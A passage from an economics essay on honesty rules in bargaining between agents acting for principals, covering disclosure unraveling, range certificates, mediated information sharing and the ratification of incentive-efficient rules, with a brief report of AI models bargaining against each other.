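The $100,000 buyer has no quarrel with honesty as such. He objects to the equal split, and a different price formula would win him over. Suppose the contract obliges both agents to prove their principals' values, transfers the machine whenever v exceeds c, and sets the price as follows:

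- (v + c)/3 + 1/6 if v exceeds c by at least 1/4
- (v + c)/2 if v exceeds c by less than 1/4

If the owners would have traded by bluffing, they trade at the same price under the honesty rule, so neither gains nor loses from it. If they would have missed the sale, they now make it and split the gain equally. No owner does worse than under bluffing, whatever the two values are.

A buyer with a value above $25,000 has a 25% chance of meeting a seller whose cost is below his value by less than $25,000. His half of the gain from such a sale averages $6,250, so the contract raises his expected payoff by 1/64 of $100,000, or about $1,563. A buyer with a value of $100,000 expects $29,688 under the contract, compared with $28,125 from bluffing. For a buyer with a value below $25,000, the expected payoff rises from zero to v²/4, where v is his value and both are in units of $100,000.

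On Monday, this contract is worth $8,333 to each owner, the same as the equal split, because it completes the same sales and treats the two sides alike. Risk-neutral owners therefore have no reason to prefer either one. But only the contract that keeps the bluffing price will still have everybody's support on Friday, so it is the better one to offer if the parties might sign late.

The contract relies on verification. Suppose instead that the owners report their values to a mediator. By the revelation principle, the buyer would have no reason to lie if the mediator allowed only the sales that bluffing would have produced, at the prices bluffing would have produced. The additional sales give him a reason. If he understates his value by a dollar, the range of seller costs that lead to these sales also falls by a dollar, so he still has a 25% chance of one, at a price a dollar lower. The lie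 therefore saves him 25 cents on average. Larger lies eventually lose him too many good sales, and his expected payoff is highest when he understates his value by $25,000. The buyer whose value is $100,000 would report $75,000 and, if the seller was honest, raise his expected payoff from $29,688 to $32,813.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem means that no other formula would solve this problem. In Holmstrom and Myerson's terms, the contract is better than bluffing at all three stages by the classical standard, but under the incentive standard it isn't eligible for comparison.

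The price formula also has to be binding, since two agents who know both values can still divide the gain very unevenly. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same AI model bargained as buyer and seller of a single good. The agents learned either only whether a profitable price existed or the buyer's exact value and the seller's exact cost. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, exact knowledge raised the agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% in talks limited to four messages. But in talks limited to one offer and one reply, it also raised the seller's share of the gain from 68.8% to 97.3% when the seller moved first, and cut it from 27.4% to 0.4% when the seller moved second.

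Longer talks made splits more even for several models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The effect was much smaller for xAI's Grok 4.7, whose sellers still took 98.7% of the gain in six-message talks when they moved first. A principal who expects to move second in talks like these would be right to refuse a rule that only reveals the values.

The contract should also oblige the owners to complete the sale. In the same experiments, three buyers and three sellers traded in auctions with one round of sealed prices. When they knew everyone's exact values, sellers asked for more, most buyers offered less, and many profitable sales failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum when the agents knew only how the buyers and the sellers ranked to 64.1% when they knew the exact values. The claim that enforced honesty rescues every worthwhile sale depends on nobody being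 able to hold out for a better price once the values are known.

Agreeing on the bluffing price may be the hardest part in practice. Here it is a one-line formula, because every value is equally likely and both sides follow a known equilibrium. Two real firms would have to estimate what they would have paid each other without the rule, and on Friday each would have every reason to say that its own bluff would have worked. They should therefore write the formula down on Monday, even though an equal split would have been enough at that point.

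### The owner who signed on Monday

Suppose the workshop owner signs the equal-split contract and then learns that the machine is worth $100,000 to him. He now expects to make $3,125 less than he would have from sealed offers, and he asks his agent to report a lower value.

He has no good complaint against the contract. The $8,333 that it was worth to him on Monday already allowed for the chance that he would turn out to be this buyer. Only his information has changed since then. Crawford (1985) reformulates Holmstrom and Myerson's paper in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* and studies how private information limits what people can achieve by contract, depending on whether they commit before or after they have it. An early commitment doesn't help much if the owner can undo it on Friday by giving his agent new instructions.

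Even owners who don't regret signing are tempted to do this. If the seller reports honestly and nobody checks the buyer's report, lowering it by a dollar saves the buyer 50 cents on every sale he still makes but loses him a few marginal sales. These effects balance when he reports two-thirds of his value, which raises his expected payoff by a third. The $100,000 buyer goes from $25,000 to $33,333. The $50,000 buyer goes from $6,250 to $8,333, even though he gains more from the rule than anybody else and would vote to keep it. So a principal's sincere support for an honesty rule is poor evidence that they will let their agent follow it.

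If the seller expects the buyer's agent to obey such instructions, she will tell her own agent to exaggerate. Both agents then submit false values to a contract that sets the price halfway between them, so the owners are back in the sealed-offer game that the contract was supposed to replace. Each owner's expected payoff, as calculated on Monday, falls from $8,333 back to $7,031. So on Monday both owners should want agents that will refuse this instruction on Friday, as long as each is confident that the other's agent will too.

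Without agents like that, the contract needs checks and penalties. The buyer who values the machine at $100,000 gains up to $8,333 by lying to an honest seller, and he keeps the better price even when caught. If checks catch one false report in four, whatever the size of the lie, the penalty has to be at least $33,333 to deter him, a third of what the machine is worth to him.

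## Would honesty spread without a mandate?

A buyer who values the machine at $100,000 would vote against a duty to disclose, but winning that vote may not keep his value secret. If other buyers can prove what the machine is worth to them, the seller will suspect that those who stay silent value it highly. She will charge the silent buyers more, which gives more of them a reason to disclose, and this can continue until no buyer benefits from staying silent. Economists call this unraveling.

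The argument that honesty would spread without a mandate depends on verifiable disclosure, which lets buyers stay silent but not lie. If buyers could lie freely, they would all claim a low value and the seller would learn nothing. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) trace the argument to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

### How the price of silence rises

Suppose everyone knows that the machine is worthless to the seller and that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. A buyer who proves his value splits the gain equally with the seller, so he pays half what the machine is worth to him. A buyer who stays silent pays half the average value among silent buyers.

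If every buyer is silent, that average is $50,000, so a silent buyer pays $25,000. A buyer who values the machine at $40,000 would pay only $20,000 if he proved it, and every buyer below $50,000 has a similar reason to disclose. Once they disclose, the seller knows the remaining silent buyers value the machine at $75,000 on average, and she raises their price to $37,500. A buyer who values it at $60,000 was better off silent at the old price, but he can now save $7,500 by disclosing.

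| Values of silent buyers | Average | Price of silence | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $100,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | buyers below $50,000 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | $75,000 | $37,500 | buyers below $75,000 |
| $75,000 to $100,000 | $87,500 | $43,750 | buyers below $87,500 |
| $87,500 to $100,000 | $93,750 | $46,875 | buyers below $93,750 |

Each round halves the silent group, and after ten rounds only buyers within about $100 of the top are still silent. The buyer at exactly $100,000 never gains by disclosing, but by the end he pays $50,000 whether he discloses or not.

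Buyers and sellers who understand the game can reach full disclosure without going through the rounds. As Ali, Kleiner and Zhang explain, full disclosure is stable because the seller can assume the worst about anyone who conceals something, so concealment doesn't profit the buyer. No other outcome is stable, because any silent group with more than one value has members below its average, and they would rather prove their values than pay the group's price. Vague statements don't help either. If a buyer proves only that his value is at most $60,000, the seller treats him as a $60,000 buyer, since anyone with a lower value could have proved a lower figure.

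Unraveling is bad for buyers on average. If nobody could prove anything, the price would stay at $25,000, and a buyer would expect to gain $28,125 before learning his value. After unraveling he expects $25,000, while the seller's expected gain rises from $18,750 to $25,000. Buyers with values below $50,000 gain from the change, and those with higher values lose. A buyer with a value of $60,000 discloses voluntarily and gains $30,000, but he would have gained $35,000 if proof had been impossible. So widespread voluntary disclosure doesn't show that the people disclosing favor the practice.

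### When a ban on lying is enough

In this example, a ban on false statements leaves a principal no privacy, even though it is milder than a duty to disclose. A principal who accepts the ban but rejects the duty presumably thinks he would keep some.

Suppose the buyer's agent may decline to answer any question but cannot lie, and the seller knows this. The seller's agent asks whether the machine is worth more than $50,000 to the buyer. If it isn't, the buyer's agent will gladly say no, so a refusal to answer means yes. The seller's agent then asks about $75,000 or $25,000, depending on the answer. Ten questions like this narrow down the buyer's value to within about $100.

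A buyer with a high value could instruct his agent to refuse all questions about value. But that only helps him if buyers with low values do the same, and doing so costs them money. The high-gain types who object to enforced honesty should therefore examine a rule that only bans lies just as closely. A platform that wants full disclosure may not need to require it if it can make lying impossible and the price responds to what buyers prove.

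### What keeps some buyers silent

Unraveling often stops before it is complete. In the examples below, the seller sets the price for silent buyers based only on those who would pay it, because the others leave without a deal.

Proving a value may require paying an auditor, or showing the seller an order book that would also be useful to a competitor. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) credit the standard model of such costs to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). If proof costs $5,000, a buyer with a value of $80,000 who discloses it pays $45,000, which is half his value plus the cost of proof. Silent buyers with values between $80,000 and $100,000 average $90,000, so they also pay $45,000. A buyer with a value above $80,000 would pay more than that if he disclosed, so he stays silent.

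The seller may also be unsure whether a silent buyer has any evidence, a possibility that Bertomeu and colleagues credit to Dye (1985). Suppose a quarter of buyers have no documents, whatever their value, and cannot prove that they have none. The price for a silent buyer then settles at $40,000, and buyers who have documents but value the machine at more than $80,000 stay silent along with those who have none. A principal could try to create this doubt by telling his agent very little. But if only high-value buyers send uninformed agents, the seller will treat an uninformed agent like a silent buyer.

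Finally, some sellers may not realize that a buyer's silence is informative. Suppose a quarter of all sellers keep charging silent buyers $25,000, and buyers can't tell these sellers from the rest. The other sellers charge silent buyers $45,000, so a silent buyer pays $40,000 on average, and buyers with values above $80,000 again stay silent.

| Obstacle | Who stays silent by choice | Who else loses |
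|---|---|---|
| Proof costs $5,000 | buyers above $80,000 | buyers below $10,000, because half their value doesn't cover the cost of proof |
| A quarter of buyers have no documents | buyers above $80,000 who have documents | buyers below $40,000 who have none and can't afford the price of silence |
| A quarter of sellers are naive | buyers above $80,000 | the naive sellers, who charge silent buyers $20,000 too little |

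In each case, most buyers still disclose, and only those with the most to hide avoid it. Such obstacles protect some of the people who would vote against an honesty rule, but much less stays secret than under ordinary bluffing.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat missing evidence as a special case of costly disclosure, in which the cost is either zero or infinite. They also point out that unraveling can be complete even when disclosure has a positive cost, contrary to a common belief, if there are enough extreme cases for silence to be confused with. Suppose every buyer values the machine at $50,000 or more, and a long tail of very high values means that buyers above any given value have an average value of twice that amount. The buyer with the lowest value in any silent group then faces a price equal to his full value. He would pay less by proving his value, since his total would be half that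 value plus $5,000, so he discloses. The same reasoning then applies to the next-lowest buyer.

Unraveling also requires a price that responds to small differences in value. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies cases where the other side has only a few possible actions. In its example, a seller can prove a product's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants nothing if she expects a quality below 1/2, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and a bundle of the product and an add-on if she expects more than that. In one version, the seller earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from the bundle.

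If the seller always proved the exact quality, he would earn 0.375 on average. He can earn about 0.56 with well-chosen vague messages. He uses one message for all qualities above 11/16 and for those between 1/4 and 5/16, so that the average is exactly 3/4 and the buyer takes the bundle. He uses another for qualities between 5/16 and 11/16, which average 1/2, and she buys the product alone. No seller in this middle group gains by proving his quality, because even one with a quality of 11/16 couldn't sell the bundle that way. Full disclosure is also stable in this example, so the theory doesn't predict which of the two will happen. A platform that sold machines at three or four list prices would give its users similar room to stay vague.

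### A buyer who proves his value to a price-setter

So far, we have assumed that a buyer who proves his value keeps half of the gain. That is generous if the seller can name a take-it-or-leave-it price, because a buyer who proves that the machine is worth $60,000 to him will then pay $60,000. The GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first in Erdogan and colleagues' shortest talks came close to this.

Without any proof, as before, the seller sets a price of $50,000 and expects $25,000, while the buyer expects $12,500. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2020) show that the buyer can't improve on this, whatever his value, if he may only prove his exact value or say nothing. Whatever price the seller charges silent buyers, everyone who values the machine above that price stays silent, because the seller would charge them their full value if they proved it. The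 silent group therefore always includes the buyers with the highest values, and the seller never gains by charging that group less than $50,000.

Many outcomes are stable here. All buyers may stay silent, in which case the option of proof changes nothing. Or they may all disclose, because the seller assumes that anyone who doesn't must value the machine at $100,000, and she then takes the whole gain. Buyers with low values disclosed in the equal-split example to get a better price, but here proof only stops the seller from assuming their values are high. Since they gain nothing either way, they have no strong reason to disclose.

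Even all-or-nothing proof helps buyers when there is a second seller. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman place two sellers at the ends of a line of length 2, with a buyer between them. He must buy from one of them, and his travel cost equals the distance. If neither seller knows where he is, both charge 2. Now suppose that buyers in the middle half of the line prove their location to both sellers, while those nearer an end prove it only to the more distant seller. The distant seller cuts its price to zero to try to win the sale, and the nearby seller has to compete with that price. The average price paid falls from 2 to 0.75, and every buyer gains.

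A buyer who is nine-tenths of the way from the midpoint to one end pays 1 if he is open with one seller and secretive with the other. If he had to prove his location to both, the nearby seller would charge him 1.8. So a duty to be open with every seller could hurt a buyer who is shopping around.

### Proving a range

With only one seller, the buyer does better if he can prove that his value lies in a range without proving the exact value. In the machine sale, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman have buyers with values above $50,000 prove only that their value is between $50,000 and $100,000. Buyers with values between $25,000 and $50,000 prove that range, those between $12,500 and $25,000 prove that one, and so on down.

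The seller's best response to each message is to charge the lowest value in the range it indicates. If she knows only that the buyer's value is between $50,000 and $100,000, she is certain to sell at $50,000. At $60,000 she would earn a fifth more per sale but lose a fifth of these buyers, so her average revenue would drop to $48,000. Each lower range is a half-sized copy of the one above it, so the same reasoning applies to every range.

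As a result, every sale goes through. Half of all buyers are in the top range and gain $25,000 on average, which adds $12,500 to the buyer's expected gain. A quarter are in the next range and gain $12,500 on average, which adds $3,125. Each further range adds a quarter as much as the one before, so the buyer's expected gain is $16,667 in total.

| When the seller names the price | Buyer | Seller | Together |
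|---|---|---|---|
| No proof possible | $12,500 | $25,000 | $37,500 |
| Every buyer proves his exact value | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Every buyer proves a range | $16,667 | $33,333 | $50,000 |

Nobody is worse off, even after learning his own value. A buyer who values the machine at $100,000 pays $50,000, as he would have without proof. A buyer who values it at $30,000 gets it for $25,000, whereas without proof he would not have bought it. The high-gain types who turned against enforced honesty with an equal split don't have the same reason to object here.

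The arrangement doesn't unravel, because the buyer at the bottom of each range pays everything the machine is worth to him, and would pay the same if he proved his exact value. The other buyers in the range pay less than the machine is worth to them, and would lose that gain by proving more. They would all like to claim a lower range, but they can't prove a falsehood. If a buyer sends an unusual message, such as a range from $40,000 to $60,000, the seller assumes that his value is at the top of it.

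In the general version of the argument, the buyer has to prove only the ceiling of the range, and the seller infers the floor from the fact that he didn't prove a lower ceiling. The workshop owner could prove his ceiling with the rival dealer's written offer of $50,000. If buyers and sellers had settled on the ranges above, he would then get a price of $25,000 without having to reveal anything about his orders or finances.

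In this setting, no sales fail when the buyer can prove a range, so a duty to disclose wouldn't add any. It would only move $16,667 from him to the seller, so she couldn't pay him enough on Monday to accept it and still come out ahead herself. The two of them only need a rule guaranteeing that what the buyer chooses to prove is true.

Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, show that this holds well beyond evenly spread values. In their model, an informed party faces a price-setter and can choose in advance what kinds of facts to make verifiable. Whenever some worthwhile sales would otherwise fail, the informed party does best by disclosing part of what they know, and every worthwhile sale then takes place.

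Their argument starts with a plan under which the seller responds to a message with a price that drives away some of the buyers who send it, although a sale to them would be worthwhile. Suppose those buyers send a separate message instead. The seller has no reason to change the price for the others, since the buyers it drove away weren't paying it anyway. But she will offer the separated buyers a lower price, because they wouldn't buy at the old one. This raises the buyer's expected gain, so a plan that loses worthwhile sales cannot be his best one. A plan that reveals everything cannot be his best one either, because it leaves him with no gain.

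The buyer has to reveal more when the seller is more tempted to hold out for a higher price. Suppose a machine is worth between $100,000 and $200,000 to the buyer and $50,000 to the seller. Without disclosure, she asks $125,000 and a quarter of sales fail. He only has to show whether his value is above or below $125,000. She then charges $125,000 if it is above and $100,000 if it is below, every sale goes through, and the joint gain rises by 19%. If the machine is instead worth $125,000 to her, sales to buyers who value it at just over $125,000 produce very little gain, so she is strongly tempted to ask for more. The buyer then has to place his value within narrower and narrower ranges the closer it is to hers, and disclosure raises the joint gain by 33%.

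Glode and colleagues conclude that regulators in such markets don't have to decide what people must disclose and only have to punish disclosures that turn out to be false. Their result is a strong argument for the mildest honesty rule, but it assumes that the party setting the price has no private information. When both sides have private values, as in most of the machine examples, the theorem doesn't guarantee that voluntary disclosure will allow every worthwhile sale to happen.

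### Monday's plan and Friday's choice

In Glode and colleagues' main model, the buyer commits to a disclosure plan before he knows his value. Many firms do something like this when they connect their inventory systems to a supplier's and let the software share data automatically. If the buyer instead waits until he knows his value to choose what to prove, he already knows which message would suit him best, and the seller wonders why he chose it.

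Under the usual definition of equilibrium, full disclosure, partial disclosure and silence are then all possible, depending on what the seller believes when she receives an unexpected message. Glode and colleagues recover their original result, in which disclosure is partial and all worthwhile sales take place, by adding either of two assumptions about how people settle on one outcome among many. The first is that they won't settle on an equilibrium if another is better for some buyers and no worse for the rest. The second is that the seller won't hold beliefs that make no sense given who would gain from sending the unexpected message. However, two strangers negotiating once could easily settle on a worse outcome.

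Ali, Kleiner and Zhang compare voluntary disclosure with an imaginary outsider who knows the buyer's value and commits in advance to a scheme for informing the seller. They show that, under three conditions, voluntary disclosure can come as close as one likes to any pair of expected payoffs the outsider could produce. The most important condition is that a buyer never gains by proving their exact value.

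In the machine example, the seller can always ignore what she hears and charge $50,000, so she never expects less than $25,000. The joint gain can't exceed $50,000, so the buyer can expect anything from nothing to $25,000, the amount he would get from enforced honesty with an equal split. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman prove that he can't get more than $16,667 with certificates that each state a single range without gaps. To get close to $25,000, he would need certificates that combine high and low values, such as "either about $20,000 or above $90,000", which a bank seems unlikely to issue.

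So the freedom to disclose can help or harm the buyer. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang describe the same dilemma in insurance, where people who may show an insurer their genetic test results could get better terms, or could in effect be forced to show them. The US Congress worried about the second possibility, and in 2008 it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops health insurers from basing contracts on such results. The law is close to the opposite of an honesty mandate, because it protects people who stay silent by preventing insurers from using what people disclose.

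A less drastic remedy is to help buyers and sellers settle on a good set of ranges. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman suggest that an intermediary could verify that a customer falls within a certain range and disclose nothing else. A negotiation platform could do this by offering only a few standard certificates, but it would have to resist pressure from customers who set prices, because they would earn more if it certified exact values.

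### What people do in practice

Unraveling occurs in laboratory experiments, but participants have to learn it. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, set up a series of markets in which sellers knew more about an item's quality than any potential buyer did, and could either reveal it or make buyers bid blind. A model in which buyers assume the worst about unrevealed items predicted behavior well. The markets approached that outcome gradually through unraveling, much as staying silent becomes more damaging with each round in the machine example.

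Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found less complete disclosure in a simple game between a sender and a receiver. Senders revealed favorable information but withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders could gain by withholding unfavorable information.

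Both experiments suggest that experience determines how far unraveling goes. A workshop owner who buys one milling machine every ten years gets almost no feedback on how he interprets silence, while a purchasing department that closes thousands of deals gets plenty. In the machine example, one naive seller in four is enough to keep a fifth of buyers silent. But neither experiment tests bargaining over private values. In the Forsythe markets, the hidden fact was the item's quality, which matters to the buyer directly as well as through the price.

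Outside the laboratory, Bertomeu and colleagues examine the earnings forecasts that managers choose to publish or withhold. This should be a favorable case for unraveling, because investors compete with each other and a firm with good news gets the full benefit in its share price. Bertomeu and colleagues fit a probit, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no choices, and estimate that disclosure costs are high on average and vary a lot. They also find many forecasts that contain bad news. If every firm faced the same known cost, managers would publish only sufficiently good news, so the bad-news forecasts suggest that costs differ between firms and that investors can't see them.

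Bertomeu and colleagues count as a cost anything that discourages a manager from disclosing, including the risk of a lawsuit and the usefulness of the information to rivals. They infer the size of the cost from the manager's choices, so the estimate gives little information about what the costs are. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple theory, in which a rational market leads everyone to disclose everything.

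Disclosure is often coarse as well as incomplete, and Glode and colleagues give credit ratings as an example. When a bond issuer requests and pays for a rating, agencies such as Moody's Analytics publish one of a limited number of grades. When investors subscribe and pay, they get continuous scores. Glode and colleagues think their mechanism may partly explain this difference, since an issuer gains from a certificate that reveals something but not everything. If so, a principal should care who pays the firm that verifies an agent's claims, because a verifier paid by the other side has reason to report the exact figure.

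## Can informed principals still agree on an honesty rule?

Owners who already know their values can still agree on an honesty rule, but how they vote can reveal something about those values. If a buyer refuses to prove his value, the seller has reason to think it is high and can raise her price. In the machine sale, the risk of a higher price could persuade even buyers who would rather bluff to accept the rule. That risk doesn't help if nobody can verify the owners' claims, because the owners then also need a reason to tell the truth.

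### Rules that rely on each side's word

Suppose it is Friday, nobody can check the owners' values, and a mediator offers to collect private reports and arrange a sale. If every value is equally likely, sealed offers already produce the largest joint gain possible without verification. A plan that helped some types of owner and hurt none would have to produce a larger gain, so no such plan exists if the owners would otherwise make sealed offers.

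If the parties would otherwise trade at a fixed price of $50,000, the mediator can win everyone's support by delivering the result that sealed offers would have produced. A buyer who values the machine at $50,000 then expects to gain $3,125 instead of nothing, and one who values it at $100,000 expects to gain $28,125 instead of $25,000. Buyers who value it at $25,000 or less, or at exactly $75,000, are no better off, but no buyer or seller is worse off.

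Dai and Merotto study this kind of mediator among competing firms that set prices. The mediator has no information of her own and announces how she will use the firms' reports. Each firm then learns its own costs or demand, reports privately, receives a private price recommendation, and charges whatever it likes. A firm can therefore misreport, ignore the recommendation, or do both.

When firms' costs are secret, the mediator can't help. If reports have any effect, a firm that reports high costs will face higher prices from its rivals. But a low-cost firm, with its wider margins, gains more from those higher prices, so it has a stronger reason to claim high costs than a firm that really has them. No scheme can keep both honest. Dai and Merotto note that this would still be true if the mediator could attach payments to the reports.

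When the secret is demand for each firm's own product, the mediator can sometimes help. A high-demand firm charges more and also gains more when its rivals charge more. But a low-demand firm would also like its rivals to charge more, so it needs a reward for admitting that its demand is low. The mediator can reward it with information. Each firm reports whether its demand is above or below a cutoff, and if every report is low, the mediator sometimes announces this. A firm that reports low demand faces lower prices from its rivals on average, but the announcement, or its absence, helps it predict those prices. A firm that reports high demand already knows there will be no announcement, so it learns nothing from the absence of one.

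That reward is large enough only if the lowest possible demand is far below the average. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each loses twice as many customers by raising its price by a dollar as it gains when its rival does. Under Dai and Merotto's formula, the lowest possible demand at a price of zero must then be less than a fifth of the average. Higher production costs loosen this requirement because firms with thinner margins care less about attracting extra customers.

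Price-setting firms always want to agree to share this kind of information before they have it, so some of them lose the deal by waiting. Timing matters more when the private information is product quality, which raises both demand and costs. Let w be the share of a quality difference that shows up in demand, with the rest showing up in costs. If the two firms compete as before, sharing agreed in advance can raise their joint profit whenever w is above 1/11. But once they know their quality, no mediator can get useful reports from them unless w is at least 1/3. For values in between, the firms would agree to share before learning their quality, but a rule that relies on their word would no longer work afterward.

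When a mediator can help, no type of firm is worse off than without her. Any firm could pick its report at random, in the same proportions as the types in the population. Its rivals would then charge, on average, what they would have charged without the mediator, so the firm could do at least as well as before. For the scheme to work, honest reporting must be at least as good for the firm as random reporting. A scheme that works would therefore win a unanimous vote on Friday, while an equal split with enforced honesty might not.

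However, the firms also get less from it. If the mediator revealed everything to every firm, each would learn the same amount whatever it reported, and a low-demand firm would have no reason to tell the truth. She therefore has to withhold information from some firms to reward others. Dai and Merotto prove that whenever sharing could raise the firms' joint profit, the best scheme for informed firms earns strictly less than one in which they gave the mediator direct access to their data beforehand. RealPage's rental software, which combined nonpublic data from competing landlords to recommend rents, resembles the direct-access scheme.

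Direct talk does even worse. In the pricing model with private demand, if prices are above costs, every firm sends the public message that would make its rivals charge the most, so no firm learns anything from the messages.

### How both sides can vote out a good rule

If both owners are free to replace a rule they signed on Monday, they may also vote on it on Friday. Holmstrom and Myerson found that informed parties may unanimously reject even an incentive-efficient rule. A variation on the machine sale shows how this can happen even though no rival rule can be better for every type.

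Suppose the seller offers the machine plain, serviced or rebuilt, at list prices and with no side payments. The buyer has either an ordinary order or a precision order to fill, and the seller's mechanics are either idle or busy. Each possibility is equally likely, and each owner knows only their own situation. Their gains, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Plain | Serviced | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
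| Buyer with an ordinary order | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Buyer with a precision order | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Seller with idle mechanics | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Seller with busy mechanics | 12 | 6 | −40 |

On Monday the parties agree to report their situations to a mediator, who picks the contract. If the mechanics are busy, the buyer gets a serviced machine. If the mechanics are idle, the buyer gets a plain machine for an ordinary order and a rebuilt one for a precision order.

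To keep the seller honest, the mediator has a machine serviced for an ordinary order even though both sides would prefer a plain one. A seller with idle mechanics expects 6 if she admits they are idle, because she gets either 12 or 0, and she also expects 6 if she claims they are busy. If the mediator gave the ordinary buyer a plain machine even when the seller reported busy mechanics, a seller with idle mechanics would expect 9 from lying. No rule that relies on the owners' reports produces a larger joint gain than this one.

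On Friday, the buyer learns that his order is ordinary. He expects to gain 10 under the rule but would gain 12 from a plain machine, so he suggests dropping the rule and buying one. The seller would get 12 instead of 6, so she agrees whatever her mechanics are doing, and the two unanimously reject an efficient rule.

A buyer with a precision order would never suggest this, but when he doesn't, the seller can work out what kind of order he has. If her mechanics are idle, she now knows that admitting it will get her nothing, while claiming that they are busy will get her 6. She therefore lies, and his expected gain falls from 35 to 20. The rule depended on the seller reporting without knowing which kind of buyer she faced, and after Friday's discussion she knows.

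Holmstrom and Myerson show that some efficient rules are durable, meaning they survive this kind of vote. Leaked information can even protect a rule. In the earlier sale with two possible values on each side, somebody might propose replacing the half-trade plan with the five-sixths plan. High-gain owners expect 33.33 from the new plan and 25 from the old one, so two high-gain owners would both lean toward voting yes. But only high-gain owners favor the switch, so if it passes, each will know that the other is high-gain. A high-gain seller facing an honest high-gain buyer could then claim to be low-gain and expect 66.67 instead of the 50 from telling the truth. Neither owner can expect honest reports under the new plan, so they have good reason to keep the old one.

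Crawford describes these difficulties as information leaking out while people bargain over which rule to have. But he also shows that, under at least one set of procedures for choosing a rule, parties who already know their values can reach the same incentive-efficient results as parties who committed to a rule before learning them. How the parties choose the rule may therefore matter as much as when they choose it. The result shows what is possible under rules that account for the incentive to lie. It doesn't show that two businesses negotiating a contract by email will find the right procedure.

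### Proposing honesty gives something away

Someone has to suggest the rule, and if an owner does so on Friday, the suggestion itself reveals information. Myerson (1983) described the proposer's dilemma in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*. To keep his information secret, the proposer must propose the same arrangement whatever he knows, but what he knows affects which arrangement he wants.

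Suppose the workshop owner proposes enforced honesty with an equal split, and the alternative is sealed offers. Buyers with values above about $85,400 would rather bluff, so the seller might infer that his value is lower than that. If she then refused, she would ask for less in the sealed offers because she believed he was less eager to buy. A buyer with a value of $100,000 might therefore propose honesty in the hope that she would refuse. The seller can anticipate this, so she shouldn't conclude from the proposal alone that his value is low. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, explain that this makes the problem harder than ordinary mechanism design, because what the other side infers from a proposal changes that side's incentives once the proposal takes effect.

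Myerson's solution is for the proposer to choose "inscrutably", which means making a proposal that reveals nothing to the other side. The contract that keeps the bluffing price and splits the gain from the rescued sales would work well here, because every buyer with a value above zero gains from it, so the seller learns almost nothing when one of them proposes it. A buyer who wants an honesty rule on Friday should suggest that contract rather than an equal split.

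Being informed is less of a problem for a proposer who can dictate the terms. Mylovanov and Tröger's *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, which shares its title with Myerson's paper, shows that with independent private values and money to transfer, an informed proposer can get the contract she would have chosen before learning her value. The paper applies this to a sale in which one of the traders is the proposer. If the buyer of the machine were the proposer and nobody could verify values, his best contract would amount to making the only offer, as in the earlier comparison. He would lose nothing by being informed, but some worthwhile sales would still fail.

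### What a refusal reveals

Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, avoid the problem of the informed proposer by having an uninformed third party propose the rule, as a negotiation platform might. The informed parties then vote simultaneously. If everyone votes yes, the rule is binding. Otherwise, they play the status quo game. Cramton and Palfrey call this vote ratification and assume that nobody can renegotiate afterwards.

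The usual participation constraint assumes that the other side learns nothing from a refusal. Cramton and Palfrey think this is implausible, because someone surprised by a refusal will ask who could have gained from it. They look for a credible veto set of types. If the other side believes that the refuser belongs to this set, every type in it does at least as well by refusing, and every type outside it does at least as well under the rule. A rule is ratifiable if no such set exists, or if there is one whose members would gain nothing by refusing.

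Cramton and Palfrey's main example is a cartel of two firms. Each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the market price is 1 minus total output. Under the proposed agreement, the firm with the lower cost produces the monopoly quantity, the other produces nothing, and they divide the revenue so that both report their costs honestly. If either firm refuses, they compete by choosing quantities. Cramton and Palfrey calculate that if a refusal reveals nothing about the refusing firm's cost, both firms prefer the cartel whatever their costs. Even the firm that gains least, with a cost of 0.22, earns 0.0999 in the cartel and about 0.093 by competing.

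But a refusal suggests that the firm has low costs, because high-cost firms gain a great deal from the cartel, which pays them to stay idle. The rival therefore expects the refuser to produce a lot and cuts its own output by about a third on average, which makes competing more profitable for the refuser. The credible veto set consists of all firms with costs below 0.444. The table shows expected profits for three types, most of them calculated from Cramton and Palfrey's assumptions.

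| Firm's cost | Cartel | Competition, if refusing reveals nothing | Competition, if refusing reveals a cost below 0.444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.172 | 0.198 |
| 0.22 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.112 |
| 0.6 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

The two low-cost firms now prefer to refuse. The firm with a cost of 0.6 still prefers the cartel, even though it could pass for a low-cost firm by refusing, so the rival is right to infer that a firm that refuses has low costs. Every type would have joined the cartel if refusals revealed nothing, but unanimous support is no longer guaranteed.

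This conclusion depends on how the rival interprets a refusal. Under a weaker standard, the intuitive criterion, the rival rules out only those types that could never gain by refusing, whatever it concluded from the refusal. It could then attribute the refusal to a firm with a cost of 0.562, and given that belief, every type would be better off in the cartel. Cramton and Palfrey object that a firm with that cost would lose by refusing, so the rival would be attributing the refusal to a firm that had no reason to refuse. That objection is fair if the firms reason carefully, but less careful firms might well sign.

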